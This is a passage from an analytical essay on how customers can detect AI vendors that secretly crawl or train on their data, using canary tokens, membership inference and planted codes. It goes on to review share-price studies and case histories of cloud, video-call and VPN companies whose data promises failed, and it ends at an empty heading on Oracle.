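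In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, created new sites that no search engine had listed and banned all crawlers from them. It then asked the AI search company Perplexity about the sites and received detailed answers. Cloudflare also reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a second crawler appeared, posing as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT's crawler stopped when Cloudflare told it to. Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's, and that fetching a page at a user's request is different from crawling.

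Showing each visitor a unique secret could settle part of such a dispute. Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) use such secrets, called canaries, in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*. A site can show every visitor a slightly different page, for example with a different invented name for the same product. If a chatbot later uses a name that only one visitor saw, then data collected by that visitor reached the chatbot, whatever the visitor called itself.

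A chatbot that gives the name may have trained on the page months ago or looked it up a second before answering. A tester can reduce this doubt by taking the page down and using the model without web access, though the vendor could still have saved a copy for its search engine.

### Why training is harder to catch

An outsider who suspects secret training can examine only the finished model. Membership inference means trying to work out from a model's behaviour whether a particular text was in its training data. The simplest form uses the probabilities a language model assigns to each next word. A model usually predicts text better if it has trained on it, so the tester measures how well it predicts the supply contract and suspects training if the prediction is unusually good.

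Much of a supply contract consists of standard clauses that any good model can predict, so a test for training data can flag contracts the model never saw. Suppose a test flags half of the contracts that a model trained on and 5% of those it didn't. If a vendor trained on 100 out of 10,000 contracts, the test would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 495, so more than 90% of its flags would be wrong.

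In practice, the tester doesn't know that the false-positive rate is 5%. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this makes ordinary membership inference unsound as proof. To measure the rate, the tester would need a second model, trained the same way but without the contract. Only the vendor could build one, and it would cost far too much.

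Researchers have often evaluated tests for detecting training data by comparing texts from before a model's training ended with texts written later. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024), by Das, Zhang and Tramèr, showed that simple methods that did not use the model at all could sort such collections better than the published tests did. These methods could use clues such as dates and topics, and the published tests may have relied on the same clues instead of signs of training.

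When researchers remove these clues, the results are much weaker. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tested models of up to 12 billion parameters whose training data was public, and most attacks did barely better than guessing. Hayes and colleagues (2025) used a stronger method that requires training many comparison models. In realistic conditions, it still ranked a text from the training data above one from outside less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A manufacturer with one contract needs a result for an individual text, and many of those results were so unstable that they were no better than a coin toss.

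### Randomly chosen planted text

Planting text lets the manufacturer calculate the false-positive rate. It generates 1,000 random codes, picks one at random to put in the contract it sends to the vendor, and keeps the other 999 secret. When the vendor releases its next model, the manufacturer ranks all 1,000 codes by how well the model predicts them. If the model never trained on the contract, the planted code is no more likely than any other to rank first, so its chance of doing so is exactly 1 in 1,000. The manufacturer doesn't need a second model or any assumption about how predictable contracts are.

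The customer needs to follow the procedure honestly. If 1,000 customers run this test on a vendor that never trains on their data, one of them should expect a false hit, and that customer is the one likely to go to a journalist. Customers should therefore register their codes with a third party before the test and repeat it with new codes if the result is surprising.

The code must also go to only one vendor, as in a canary test. Otherwise the model might have learned it legitimately from someone else's copy. Even with only one recipient, a hit proves that the model trained on the code, but not how the vendor got it. Thieves might have stolen the contract and posted it online, where the vendor's crawler found it.

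The main weakness of planted text is that models tend not to retain text that appears only a few times in their training data. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted made-up sequences in the training data of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. They could not detect medium-length sequences that appeared 100 times. With longer sequences repeated 1,000 times, the test ranked a planted sequence above an unplanted one 75% of the time. Wei, Wang and Jia (2024) could reliably detect random codes in BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, when the codes had appeared at least 90 times. Larger models generally memorise more, so planted text may be easier to detect in the newest models than these older experiments suggest.

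Better-designed codes also improve detection. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (2025), Panda, Tang and colleagues planted text in the data for fine-tuning, a short additional round of training on a small collection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, their test detected 49.6% of the planted texts on one small model, compared with 4.2% for earlier designs. This is encouraging for cases where a vendor fine-tunes a model on customers' files, but each text has far more influence in a small collection than in the enormous data used to build a model from scratch.

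A business customer could easily repeat a code many times. If the manufacturer's software includes the code in a heading sent with every request, the vendor could receive it thousands of times a month. But developers usually remove duplicates before training, and filters for low-quality text may discard random codes. A vendor could also have another model rewrite customers' files into new training examples, which would keep the useful content and lose the code. Many vendors also don't let customers see the probabilities that the test needs, and a customer who can only read the replies will detect the code only if the model repeats it outright.

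A positive result from a well-run test would be serious evidence against a vendor, but a negative one should reassure customers very little. If the test would catch a cheating vendor one time in five, a customer that initially saw a 50% chance of secret training should lower its estimate only to 44% after a negative result. Five years without a scandal would lower the estimate by about as much if secret training had a 5% chance of coming to light each year.

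## What share prices show about the cost of exposure

The risk of being caught deters a vendor from breaking its promises only if exposure would cost it a lot. For a publicly traded company, researchers can estimate that cost from how far the share price falls when the news comes out. They have done so for hundreds of frauds, pollution cases and data breaches. None of the studies below covers an AI vendor that secretly trained on customers' files, so their results apply only partly to such a case.

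### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much news cost a company's shareholders by comparing the share price with the price investors would have expected without the news. Suppose that over the past year, a software company's shares typically rose 1.2% when the market rose 1%. A newspaper then reports that the company has been selling its customers' files. The market rises 0.5% that day, so the shares should have risen 0.6%, but they fall 1.4%. The difference of 2 percentage points is called the abnormal return. If the company was worth $50 billion, the news cost its shareholders about $1 billion.

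Part of that $1 billion is unrelated to reputation. Investors may expect the company to pay a $100 million fine and $200 million in damages, and to spend another $100 million repairing its systems. Subtracting these costs leaves a reputational penalty of $600 million, or 1.2% of the company's value. This is what investors expect the company to lose because customers leave or pay less, and because lenders and suppliers offer worse terms.

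The method attributes any loss the researchers fail to subtract to reputation. If the company stops selling the files, for example, the reputational penalty includes the profit lost from those sales. The estimate also depends on investors correctly predicting, within a few days, how customers will behave over many years.

One case is weak evidence, because share prices also move for unrelated reasons. If the company's shares move about 2% from their expected path on an ordinary day, a 2% fall could easily be chance. In an average over 100 unrelated cases, these random movements mostly cancel out, and the typical error shrinks to 0.2%.

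### Fraud, false accounts and pollution

Karpoff and Lott published an early study of this kind in 1993. According to the University of Washington, companies accused of defrauding private parties lost an average of $60.8 million in share value. Fines, compensation and other legal costs explained only 5.5% of the loss, and Karpoff and Lott attributed the rest to lost sales and higher costs.

Companies that publish false accounts lose much more. In *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008) examined 585 cases of financial misreporting in which American authorities took action between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38% of their value as the news came out. The researchers estimated that about a quarter of the loss corrected share prices that false accounts had inflated, and that legal penalties explained another 9% or so of the loss. The remaining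 two thirds, roughly 25% of the average company's value, was the reputational penalty.

The penalty was larger at companies that relied more on implicit contracts, which no court would enforce. This fits Klein and Leffler's theory. Customers of AI services also rely on conduct they could rarely prove in court. But a company caught lying in its accounts has trouble raising money because investors no longer believe its figures. An AI vendor caught lying about its training data might still have accurate accounts, so a 25% penalty is probably much too high an estimate for it.

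Polluters seem to lose hardly any reputation. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost share value, but only about as much as their legal penalties. A summary by the asset manager Mirova puts the average loss at 0.62% of company value. Companies that later paid larger fines or damages lost more, while the type of environmental harm made no difference. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) repeated the analysis, extended it to more recent cases, and found no significant reputational penalty in either period.

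Fraudsters and polluters differ in many ways, so this contrast doesn't establish that it matters who the victims are. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2017) makes a closer comparison. Between 2001 and early 2011, Britain's financial regulator and the London Stock Exchange normally kept an investigation secret until they had settled the penalty, so investors learned of the misconduct, the fine and any compensation on the same day.

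Armour and colleagues started with 341 announcements and dropped those about individuals and unlisted companies. They then removed cases in which the news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unclear, or other news could have moved the price. This left 40 cases. The table gives averages as a share of company value, with the change in share price measured over three days.

| | Harm to customers or investors (26 cases) | Harm to outsiders (14 cases) |
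|---|---|---|
| Change in share price | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fines | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | None |
| Reputational penalty | 2.31% | None detected |

The first group includes companies that sold people unsuitable mortgage policies, and the second includes banks with poor checks against money laundering. Cases in the second group, where the harm fell on outsiders, brought slightly higher fines but no detectable loss of reputation. Across all 40 cases, Armour and colleagues put the reputational penalty at nearly nine times the fines. Their figures imply that it was about five times the fines and compensation combined.

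The researchers also tested whether the penalty was simply lost profit from the forbidden activity. If so, companies whose misconduct had clearly raised profits should have lost more than the others, and they didn't. But with so few cases, the test could have missed a moderate difference. The gap between the two kinds of harm also shrank from 2.8 percentage points to 1.5 when the researchers allowed for company size, the 2007 financial crisis and other factors.

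### Are people whose data is misused customers or outsiders?

Companies lose reputation mainly when they harm those they trade with. A possible explanation is that customers who learn that a company has cheated them can leave or demand a lower price, while people who live downstream from its factory can't, because they never bought anything from it.

An AI vendor can harm both customers and outsiders by misusing a single file. Training on a manufacturer's supply contract can harm the manufacturer, which is a paying customer, and the supplier named in the contract, which may never have dealt with the vendor. Writers whose books were pirated are usually outsiders too. If the pattern holds, a vendor would lose much more reputation by secretly training on customers' files than by training on pirated books, even if a court ordered larger damages over the books.

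People who use a free chatbot fall between paying customers and outsiders. They can leave, but the vendor loses little revenue when one does. Harm to outsiders can also worry customers if it suggests that the vendor is careless about its obligations in general. A law firm that reads about a vendor using pirated books may wonder what the vendor does with the firm's files.

Armour and colleagues counted failures to protect consumers' confidential information as harm to customers or investors. This seems right for business customers of AI services, who pay partly for confidentiality. But the 2.31% loss they found is an average over many kinds of misconduct, and studies of data breaches have found smaller losses.

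### What happens to share prices after a data breach

In *What is the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms?*, Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2018) studied hacks of listed companies between 2005 and 2014. Shares fell by an average of 0.76% over three days. When hackers took social security numbers or financial data, such as card details, the fall was 1.12%, or about $607 million for the average company. Other attacks had little effect on share prices. These losses include legal costs and repairs.

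After thefts of financial data, companies' sales grew more slowly for three years, which suggests that some customers left. The slowdown was mostly among large companies and retailers. Boards cut bonuses as a share of chief executives' pay, so the executives bore some of the cost.

Akey, Lewellen and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Corporate Reputations*, found that share prices fell by 1% to 1.5%. The companies' market value also stayed lower relative to their book value (assets minus debts in the accounts) for up to five years. In surveys, consumers thought less of the companies' brands.

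Companies responded to breaches by spending on their image as well as their security. They gave about $700,000 to $1.5 million a year more to charity than unaffected companies, and they raised wages if the breach had exposed employees' records. They did not advertise more. A large AI vendor could easily afford such donations, and if they worked, it could regain trust without changing how it handles data. The long slump in breached companies' valuations suggests that donations don't work quickly.

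Tanimura and Wehrly reached a different conclusion in *The Market Value and Reputational Effects from Lost Confidential Information*, which covers 152 incidents between 2000 and 2007. Shares fell by only 0.23% over two days. The researchers estimated direct costs, such as notifying customers and paying lawyers, at 0.27% of company value, so none of the fall was left to attribute to reputation. Shares barely moved when companies lost their customers' data, but losing employees' data brought a reputational penalty of 0.46%. One possible reason is that unhappy employees can work less hard, which may hurt a company more than customers' complaints.

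The overall result may depend on how the researchers averaged the losses. They assumed a direct cost of $3.9 million per incident, which is a lot for a small company but trivial for a very large one. Averaging percentages gives both the same weight. In dollars, the average loss in share value was $136 million, far more than the assumed cost. But the dollar average isn't reliable either, because the largest companies dominate it and their value can change by hundreds of millions of dollars on an ordinary day.

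In *Do data breaches damage reputation?* (2021), Makridis studied 45 companies between 2002 and 2018. He found that the value of a company's reputation rose by 26% to 29% after an average breach. It fell only after the largest and most prominent breaches, by 5% to 9%.

An ordinary breach is unlikely to improve a company's reputation by a quarter. Kamiya and colleagues found that hackers tend to hit large, well-known companies with good growth prospects. The reputations of such companies may have been rising anyway, and some may also have earned credit for handling a small breach well. The fall after the largest breaches is more plausible, and it suggests that an average over all breaches hides the cases that damage reputation most.

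### An average loss that could be chance

*Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether share prices reliably fall after cyber incidents. The researchers narrowed 106,248 news headlines down to 167 incidents at 73 North American companies between 2012 and 2022. Shares fell by roughly 0.7% to 0.9% over three days, much as in earlier studies. But after they corrected two possible errors, they could no longer rule out that the fall was due to chance.

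To judge whether an average loss might be due to chance, researchers divide it by its standard error, the typical size of the random error in the average. In a large sample, a ratio of 2 or more would arise by chance only about 5% of the time. If they underestimate the standard error, the ratio will be too high and the evidence of a real loss will look stronger than it is.

This can happen because share prices swing more when there is important news. If a share that normally strays 2% a day strays 4% on such days, the standard error for 100 unrelated cases is 0.4%, not the 0.2% calculated earlier. Shares in similar companies also tend to move together, so 100 technology companies provide less evidence than 100 unrelated ones. Celeny and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.012 between the companies' unexplained price movements. By their formula, even a correlation this small would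 increase the standard error for 100 companies by almost half.

For a group of 126 incidents, the ratio was 2.6 without corrections. It fell to 2.1 when the researchers allowed for shares moving together, and to 1.2 when they also allowed for the bigger swings. The first correction may be too strict, because shares moving together matters mainly when incidents happen on the same days, and these were spread over almost nine years. But the second correction seems to account for most of the drop, and it is well justified.

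The corrected result doesn't rule out a loss. The average fall in this group was 0.84%, and a ratio of 1.2 is compatible with no loss but also with a loss of about 2%. A real penalty of 1% could easily go undetected in a sample this size.

Celeny and colleagues compared ten types of incident, and only data breaches had a statistically significant effect on share prices, with an average fall of about 1.3%. This could be luck, because the estimate passed only the loosest of their three thresholds, which one in ten comparisons would pass by chance. But a second method gave a similar fall and somewhat stronger evidence, and the figure resembles those of Kamiya and colleagues and Akey and colleagues, so a loss of around 1% seems reasonably credible. Losses vary enormously between companies, with an average cost to shareholders of $1.9 billion per data breach and a median of $105 million.

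A later version of the study, *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents* by Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, also emphasises an average fall of 5.2% at healthcare companies. The 2024 version puts healthcare companies' total loss at $12 billion and their average loss at $1.2 billion, which implies only about ten incidents. Patients' records may be unusually sensitive, but that is too few incidents to establish it.

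### Why the studies disagree

Researchers can study only the breaches that become public. Before 2005, California was the only American state with a breach disclosure law. Tanimura and Wehrly found 15 incidents from before 2005 and 42 in 2005 alone, so early samples probably contain mostly breaches too big to hide. These samples were also very small. In the earlier studies that Tanimura and Wehrly review, share price reactions range from a 9% fall after four thefts of credit card data to a 1.4% rise after 22 losses of confidential information.

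The two studies also cover different kinds of incident. Kamiya and colleagues included only attacks by malicious outsiders, whereas more than a third of Tanimura and Wehrly's incidents involved stolen hardware, such as laptops. This difference can't explain the conflict, because investors in Tanimura and Wehrly's sample didn't react less to stolen hardware. Shares fell by 0.37% after hardware thefts and barely moved after incidents on the internet.

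If rumours spread a week before a company confirms a breach, the share price may fall then, and a study of the three days around the announcement will miss the loss. In Britain, regulators tried to keep investigations secret, but Armour and colleagues still found earlier public information in 28 of 83 cases. When they put the leaked and unclear cases back into the sample, the average fall in cases of harm to customers or investors was 1.32%, about half the original figure, even though they had tried to include the losses from the leaks.

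The length of the window also matters. In the 2012–2022 data, shares rose before the incidents, so the average change over 11 days was close to zero. But research by Lending, Minnick and Schorno, cited by Maréchal and colleagues, found companies' shares 3.5% lower over the year after a breach. A year may capture more of the damage because customers need time to leave. However, random movements of 2% a day add up to about 32% over a year. Even the average across 100 companies would typically be off by about 3%, so a 3.5% loss would be hard to tell from chance.

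The studies disagree about which kinds of exposed data lead to losses. Kamiya and colleagues found losses when hackers took social security numbers or financial details, but Tanimura and Wehrly found no significant loss for social security numbers. With a supply contract, the risk is that a competitor who knows its prices could win the manufacturer's next order, not that a thief could empty a bank account.

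### Why a deliberate lie may cost more than a breach

A company that is hacked is both a victim and at fault. Customers may decide that it was careless or unlucky, and that its competitors could be hacked next. But a vendor that secretly trained on customers' files after promising not to did so deliberately, which gives customers reason to doubt its other promises too.

There is some evidence that blame matters. Tanimura and Wehrly describe Mitchell and Maloney's study of plane crashes, which found that airlines lost reputation after pilot errors but not after crashes that were neither the pilot's nor the airline's fault. Kamiya and colleagues found that share-price losses were much larger when a company had suffered another attack within the past year. They were also 6 percentage points larger when there was no evidence that the board monitored the company's risks.

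Investors may also punish secrecy. *The Effect of Data Breaches on Shareholder Wealth* (Gatzlaff and McCullough, 2010) examined 77 breaches between 2004 and 2006 and found that companies lost more market value if they were less forthcoming about the details. This might encourage a vendor to be open about a mistake that will become public anyway. However, companies may have said least about their worst breaches, which could also explain the larger losses, and the study couldn't include companies that kept their breaches secret.

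Data handling is also more central to an AI vendor's business. Akey and colleagues studied breaches partly because they rarely affect a company's products. They note that a leak of employee records at Coca-Cola doesn't change how its drinks taste. But a manufacturer that sends confidential contracts to an AI service is paying partly for the service to keep them confidential.

Stolen card numbers can lead to fraud within days, while secret training may never cause any visible harm. The vendor can also dispute the evidence, and customers who depend on its model may want to believe its denial. An exposed lie could therefore cost the vendor less than a bad data breach if the proof is weak.

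The British estimate of 2.31% is probably a better guide to the cost of a proven lie than the average loss after a data breach, because a regulator had established that the companies had wronged their own customers or investors. That figure is a share of the company's whole value, whereas the exposure loss λ is a share of the trust rent alone. If customers' trust accounted for a fifth of a vendor's value, a 2.31% penalty would mean an exposure loss of about 12%. The hypothetical vendor with a discount factor of 0.9 would then need a chance of exposure of about 10% a year to stay honest, twice the rough guess for secret training at a large lab.

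### Companies without a share price

Event studies leave out companies whose shares don't trade publicly, including many AI start-ups and small inference providers. Investors revalue a private company when it raises money, perhaps once a year. If a scandal breaks between two funding rounds and the company's value still rises from $10 billion to $15 billion, nobody can tell whether it would otherwise have reached $16 billion.

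Results for listed companies may not apply to small private ones. Celeny and colleagues excluded companies worth less than $300 million, and the average company Armour and colleagues studied was worth more than £23 billion. Armour and colleagues found that smaller companies lost a larger share of their value, though this result did not hold in all of their checks. A start-up that sells a single AI service has no other business to offset the loss, so it could plausibly lose far more than 2% of its value.

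Even a listed vendor's share price may barely reflect a serious loss if AI is a small part of its business. Suppose an AI service makes up 5% of a technology company's value, and a scandal destroys a fifth of that 5%. The company's shares should fall by 1%, less than they might move on an ordinary day. An event study could easily miss the loss, although the service's managers would notice it. Sales and renewal figures for the service would be much better evidence.

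## Cloud and privacy services whose data promises failed

The histories of cloud, video-call and VPN companies show what customers did after a scandal, whereas share prices reflect what investors expected them to do. As with AI vendors, customers hand these companies data and can't see what happens to it. Most of the companies below kept growing after their failures became public. Failures that never became public are missing from these examples.

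### Microsoft's stolen key

Businesses and governments that keep their email in Microsoft's cloud expect only authorised people to read it. In May 2023, a hacking group linked to China began reading some of that email. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) counts 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals among the victims, including the US commerce secretary. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

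The hackers had obtained a Microsoft signing key, which let them create login passes that Microsoft's systems would accept as genuine. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. A separate flaw let the key open business accounts too. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers had got the key.

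A customer, the State Department, discovered the intrusion. It had bought a premium licence that logged each access to its mail, and its staff had written their own alert for suspicious entries. The Commerce Department had no such licence, so Microsoft had not collected those logs for it, and the department couldn't search them itself even after Microsoft warned it. The chance of detecting the hackers therefore depended partly on which customers had paid for logging, and the Board recommended that cloud providers include such logs at no extra charge.

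Microsoft disclosed the intrusion in July 2023. In September it published an explanation of how the key had probably leaked, but soon realised that it had no evidence for a central part of it. It admitted this to the Board in November but did not correct the explanation until March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

The Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture "was inadequate and requires an overhaul". Judging by revenue, customers hardly reacted. Microsoft's cloud revenue grew by 23% to about $137 billion in the year to June 2024, and by a similar percentage the year after. Chief executive Satya Nadella kept his job. He asked for a smaller cash bonus because of the security failures, but his total pay still rose to about $79 million. Still, the criticism seems to have had some effect inside the company. Joyce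 (2024), who served on the Board, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to improve its basic security.

### Snowflake and the problem of shared blame

Snowflake stores and analyses large collections of business data. In April 2024, investigators traced stolen records to one customer's Snowflake account, according to Candid.Technology's *UNC5537 targets Snowflake customer databases in extensive data theft*. Thieves soon offered data from other customers on crime forums and demanded money from the victims, including Ticketmaster and the bank Santander. The Cloud Security Alliance puts the proceeds at more than $2 million.

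The thieves logged in with stolen passwords rather than breaking into Snowflake itself. According to SecurityWeek's *Snowflake Attacks*, the security company Mandiant, which helped with the investigation, found that about 165 organisations were affected and that malicious software had copied the passwords from computers outside Snowflake's control. The targeted accounts lacked multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone.

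Cloud contracts usually divide responsibility for security. The provider protects the data centres and the software, while the customer protects its passwords and chooses its settings. Under this shared responsibility, the thefts were the customers' fault. Computer Weekly's *More than 160 Snowflake customers hit in targeted data theft spree* describes the victims as organisations that had failed to pay proper attention to their credentials. But Snowflake had chosen to let a password alone open a database containing millions of people's records. It could have required a second proof of identity, and later that year it made one the default for new accounts.

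When responsibility for a breach is unclear, the provider's reputation can suffer too little or too much. Customers who think the victims were careless have no reason to leave, so the provider loses less than its own choices might deserve. Yet the first victims' disclosures pointed to a breach of Snowflake itself, which CyberInsider notes the company denied. If that impression had lasted, Snowflake's reputation would have suffered for a break-in that never happened. AI services divide responsibility in a similar way when a promise such as zero data retention (ZDR) depends on the customer changing several settings. A vendor that stored a copy of a manufacturer's contract might plausibly answer that the manufacturer had left caching on.

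Snowflake had initially spoken of a "limited number" of affected customers, according to CyberMaterial's *UNC5537 Attacks Snowflake Customers* (2024). The 165 customers were under 2% of its total of more than 9,820. Over the financial year that ended in January 2025, product revenue rose by 30% and the number of customers by 19%, according to Quartr's *Snowflake (SNOW) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). Net revenue retention was 126%, meaning that existing customers were spending about a quarter more than they had a year earlier. Snowflake (2026) reported the same rate for the quarter to April 2026. Revenue had grown faster before the thefts, but growth had already been slowing.

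### The certificate company that lost everything

DigiNotar, a small Dutch company, sold certificates, the files that browsers use to check that a website is what it claims to be. Its business depended on its promise to issue them only to a site's real owner. In the summer of 2011, an intruder broke in and issued more than 500 false ones. DigiNotar noticed in July but didn't tell the public or browser makers. It cancelled the false certificates it found but missed one for Google.

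In late August, a Gmail user in Iran saw a warning in the Chrome browser and asked about it on a Google help forum. Somebody was using a false DigiNotar certificate to intercept Iranians' connections to Google. Within days, the major browser makers stopped accepting DigiNotar's certificates and the Dutch government took over its operations. The company went bankrupt in September.

DigiNotar's customers had to leave once a handful of browser makers rejected its certificates, because a certificate that browsers reject is useless. The browser makers could easily do without one small Dutch supplier. OpenRouter was in a similar position to the browser makers when it removed three inference providers in 2026. The proof against DigiNotar was also unusually clear, because the false certificate carried the company's own digital signature.

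### Zoom's end-to-end encryption

In a call with end-to-end encryption, only the participants hold the keys, so the company that carries the call can't listen in. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), America's consumer protection agency, Zoom had claimed to offer this since at least 2016. But Zoom kept keys that could have given it access to customers' meetings. The FTC also alleged that Zoom had stored some recordings unencrypted for up to 60 days, even though it had told customers that it encrypted them as soon as the meeting ended.

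The Intercept exposed the false claim in March 2020, when the pandemic had suddenly made Zoom famous. Positively Osceola reports that Zoom first defended its wording, saying "end to end" meant that the connection was encrypted "from Zoom end point to Zoom end point". In a later blog post, quoted in PhoneArena's *Zoom lied about using end-to-end encryption and is lightly spanked*, Zoom acknowledged "a discrepancy" between the accepted definition and its own but said it had never meant to deceive anyone.

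This is perhaps the closest of these cases to an AI vendor lying about training. Calls worked equally well whether or not Zoom held the keys, so customers could not detect the problem by using the service. Nobody showed that Zoom had listened to a meeting, and any harm stayed invisible. One difference is that Zoom's app runs on customers' computers, where outside experts could study how it encrypted calls. Even so, a false statement on the company's website stood for about four years, until soon after the company became important enough for journalists and researchers to scrutinise.

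A few customers left quickly. New York City's schools stopped using Zoom in early April 2020, partly because strangers were interrupting lessons, and allowed it again in May after the company made changes. Overall, Zoom's user base grew from 10 million in December 2019 to 300 million in April 2020, and Good Morning America reported in November that its share price had risen by more than 400% since January. The founder, Eric Yuan, remained chief executive.

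The pandemic makes these numbers a poor measure of how much customers cared. People needed video calls immediately, so a company that would otherwise have lost a tenth of its customers could still have grown many times over. But Zoom clearly thought encryption mattered to some customers, since it introduced actual end-to-end encryption in October 2020.

The FTC settlement required Zoom to run a security programme and get outside assessments every two years. It provided no refunds and didn't require Zoom to notify customers of the false claims. Two of the five commissioners dissented. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, observed that the settlement offered injured consumers no remedy.

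### VPN companies that promised to keep no logs

A VPN (virtual private network) service passes customers' internet traffic through its own servers, so websites receive the server's address instead of the customer's. Many VPN companies promise to keep no logs, since a log could link a customer to what they did online. Customers can't inspect the servers, which makes this promise much like an AI vendor's promise of zero data retention. But police and courts sometimes test it by demanding the logs.

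PureVPN advertised that it kept no logs, but in October 2017 an FBI agent's affidavit against an alleged cyberstalker in Massachusetts revealed that the company had helped identify him. Its records showed that the same customer had connected from the suspect's home and workplace. PureVPN argued that it had recorded only connections, not what customers did online, and that its privacy policy had disclosed this, though a customer who had read only the advertisement would have felt misled.

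IPVanish, a VPN service, promised to keep no logs. In 2016, American investigators asked its then owner about a customer suspected of sharing child abuse images. The company first replied that it had no records, but after a second demand it handed over the customer's name, real internet address and connection times. The public learned of this two years later from a court document. By then IPVanish had a new owner, which blamed the old one and repeated the no-logs promise under the same name. Customers had to decide whether to trust the new management.

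In other cases, investigators reportedly got little or no customer data. In 2016, Private Internet Access answered an FBI subpoena about a man accused of making bomb threats. According to the criminal complaint, the only useful information it provided was that the IP addresses belonged to servers on America's east coast. Turkish investigators seized an ExpressVPN server while looking into the murder of the Russian ambassador in December 2016, and the company says they found no customer logs. In April 2023, Swedish police brought a warrant to Mullvad's Gothenburg office to seize computers containing customer data. Mullvad says it explained that no such data existed, and the police left without taking anything.

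These tests vary in strength. A company that answers a subpoena with "we have nothing" could be lying, though lying to federal investigators can lead to prison. A seizure is better evidence because outsiders can search the machine, but it covers only one server at one moment. VPN companies also publicise the cases where they had no logs to hand over, while cases where they did have logs tend to emerge only if prosecutors mention them in court. Still, a company that has faced several such demands without being caught breaking its promise is much more credible than one with only a clean record, because someone with legal powers has looked for a violation.

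Both PureVPN and IPVanish stayed in business. Neither publishes figures showing how many subscribers left, so it is impossible to say whether customers forgave them or new customers never heard about the broken promises. PureVPN later hired outside auditors to check its no-logs promise, which suggests it had felt some pressure.

### How Google and Uber hid their mistakes

In March 2018, Google found a bug in its social network, Google+. Outside apps could read details such as email addresses and occupations that users had shared only with friends. Smith (2018), a Google vice president, wrote in *Project Strobe* that the bug might have affected up to 500,000 accounts, and that up to 438 apps might have used the faulty connection. Google fixed the bug immediately but did not disclose it until October 8, the day the Wall Street Journal published an article about it.

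Smith said the company had considered whether it could identify the affected users, whether anyone had misused the data, and whether users or developers could do anything in response, and had decided that the case met none of its thresholds for telling people. Another possible explanation is that Google wanted to avoid attention from regulators. ISS, a firm that advises investors, reports that Google's legal and policy staff allegedly warned in an April 2018 memo of "immediate regulatory interest" if the news got out. Facebook was then facing public anger over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained its users' data. Both explanations could be true, but a company that applies its own criteria in private can easily reach the conclusion that suits it.

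Google kept the relevant logs for only two weeks to protect privacy, so it couldn't confirm which users the bug had affected. It found no evidence of misuse, but that is weak reassurance about a bug that may have existed for three years. AI vendors that promise to delete data quickly would have the same problem, because short retention protects customers from theft but also destroys the evidence of what happened to their data.

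Google closed the consumer version of Google+, though it had little to lose, since 90% of visits lasted less than five seconds. Insurance Journal's *Court Says Google Must Face Shareholder Lawsuit Over Hiding Security Risks* (2021) notes that shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by more than 6% in three days. Much of that fall was probably unrelated to the bug, since the American stock market fell by more than 3% on October 10 alone. Alphabet later paid $350 million to settle the investors' lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Investors Land $350 Million to Settle Data-Privacy Suit* (2024). Google+ users got $7.5 million between them, at most $12 each, according to Silicon UK.

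Google found a second bug in Google+ in November 2018, fixed it within a week and announced it in December (Thacker, 2018, *Expediting changes to Google+*). The company may have learned from its handling of the first bug. But it also had less to lose by disclosing this time, because it had already decided to close the service and journalists were watching.

Uber went further, as the federal appeals judge McKeown (2025) describes in *USA v. Sullivan*. Hackers stole data on Uber's drivers in 2014, and the FTC was still investigating the company's security when other hackers got in by almost the same method in October 2016. They took data including the names and licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. The security chief, Joseph Sullivan, learned of the theft in November, about ten days after he testified to the FTC about how the company protected such data. His team knew that the news would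 "play very badly based on previous assertions".

Uber paid the hackers only $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement to keep quiet. The payment went through its bug bounty programme, which normally rewards researchers for reporting security flaws. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, but not the company's general counsel, and then approved new statements to the FTC that Uber's data was encrypted. Uber acted like the seller in Pei's model who pays an unhappy customer to delete a review.

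The secret lasted about a year. When Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in the autumn of 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely claimed that the hackers had downloaded nothing. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and announced the breach, which had also exposed the details of 57 million customers. Uber later paid $148 million to settle with the American states, and the FTC tightened its agreement with the company. A jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his case, according to MLex's *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction* (2026).

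Uber's revenue rose by about 42% in 2018, even though passengers could have switched to a rival app in a minute. In January 2017, by the company's own later account, hundreds of thousands of people had stopped using Uber within days because they thought it was undermining a taxi strike against President Trump's travel ban. A year-old data theft with no visible victims seems to have had much less effect on passengers.

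At both companies, fear of bad publicity and angry regulators made silence more attractive. Uber had more reason to fear disclosure in 2016 than in 2014 because the authorities were already watching it. Sullivan's conviction may discourage such silence, since an executive considering a similar payment now risks a criminal record as well as the company's money.

### Oracle's denial

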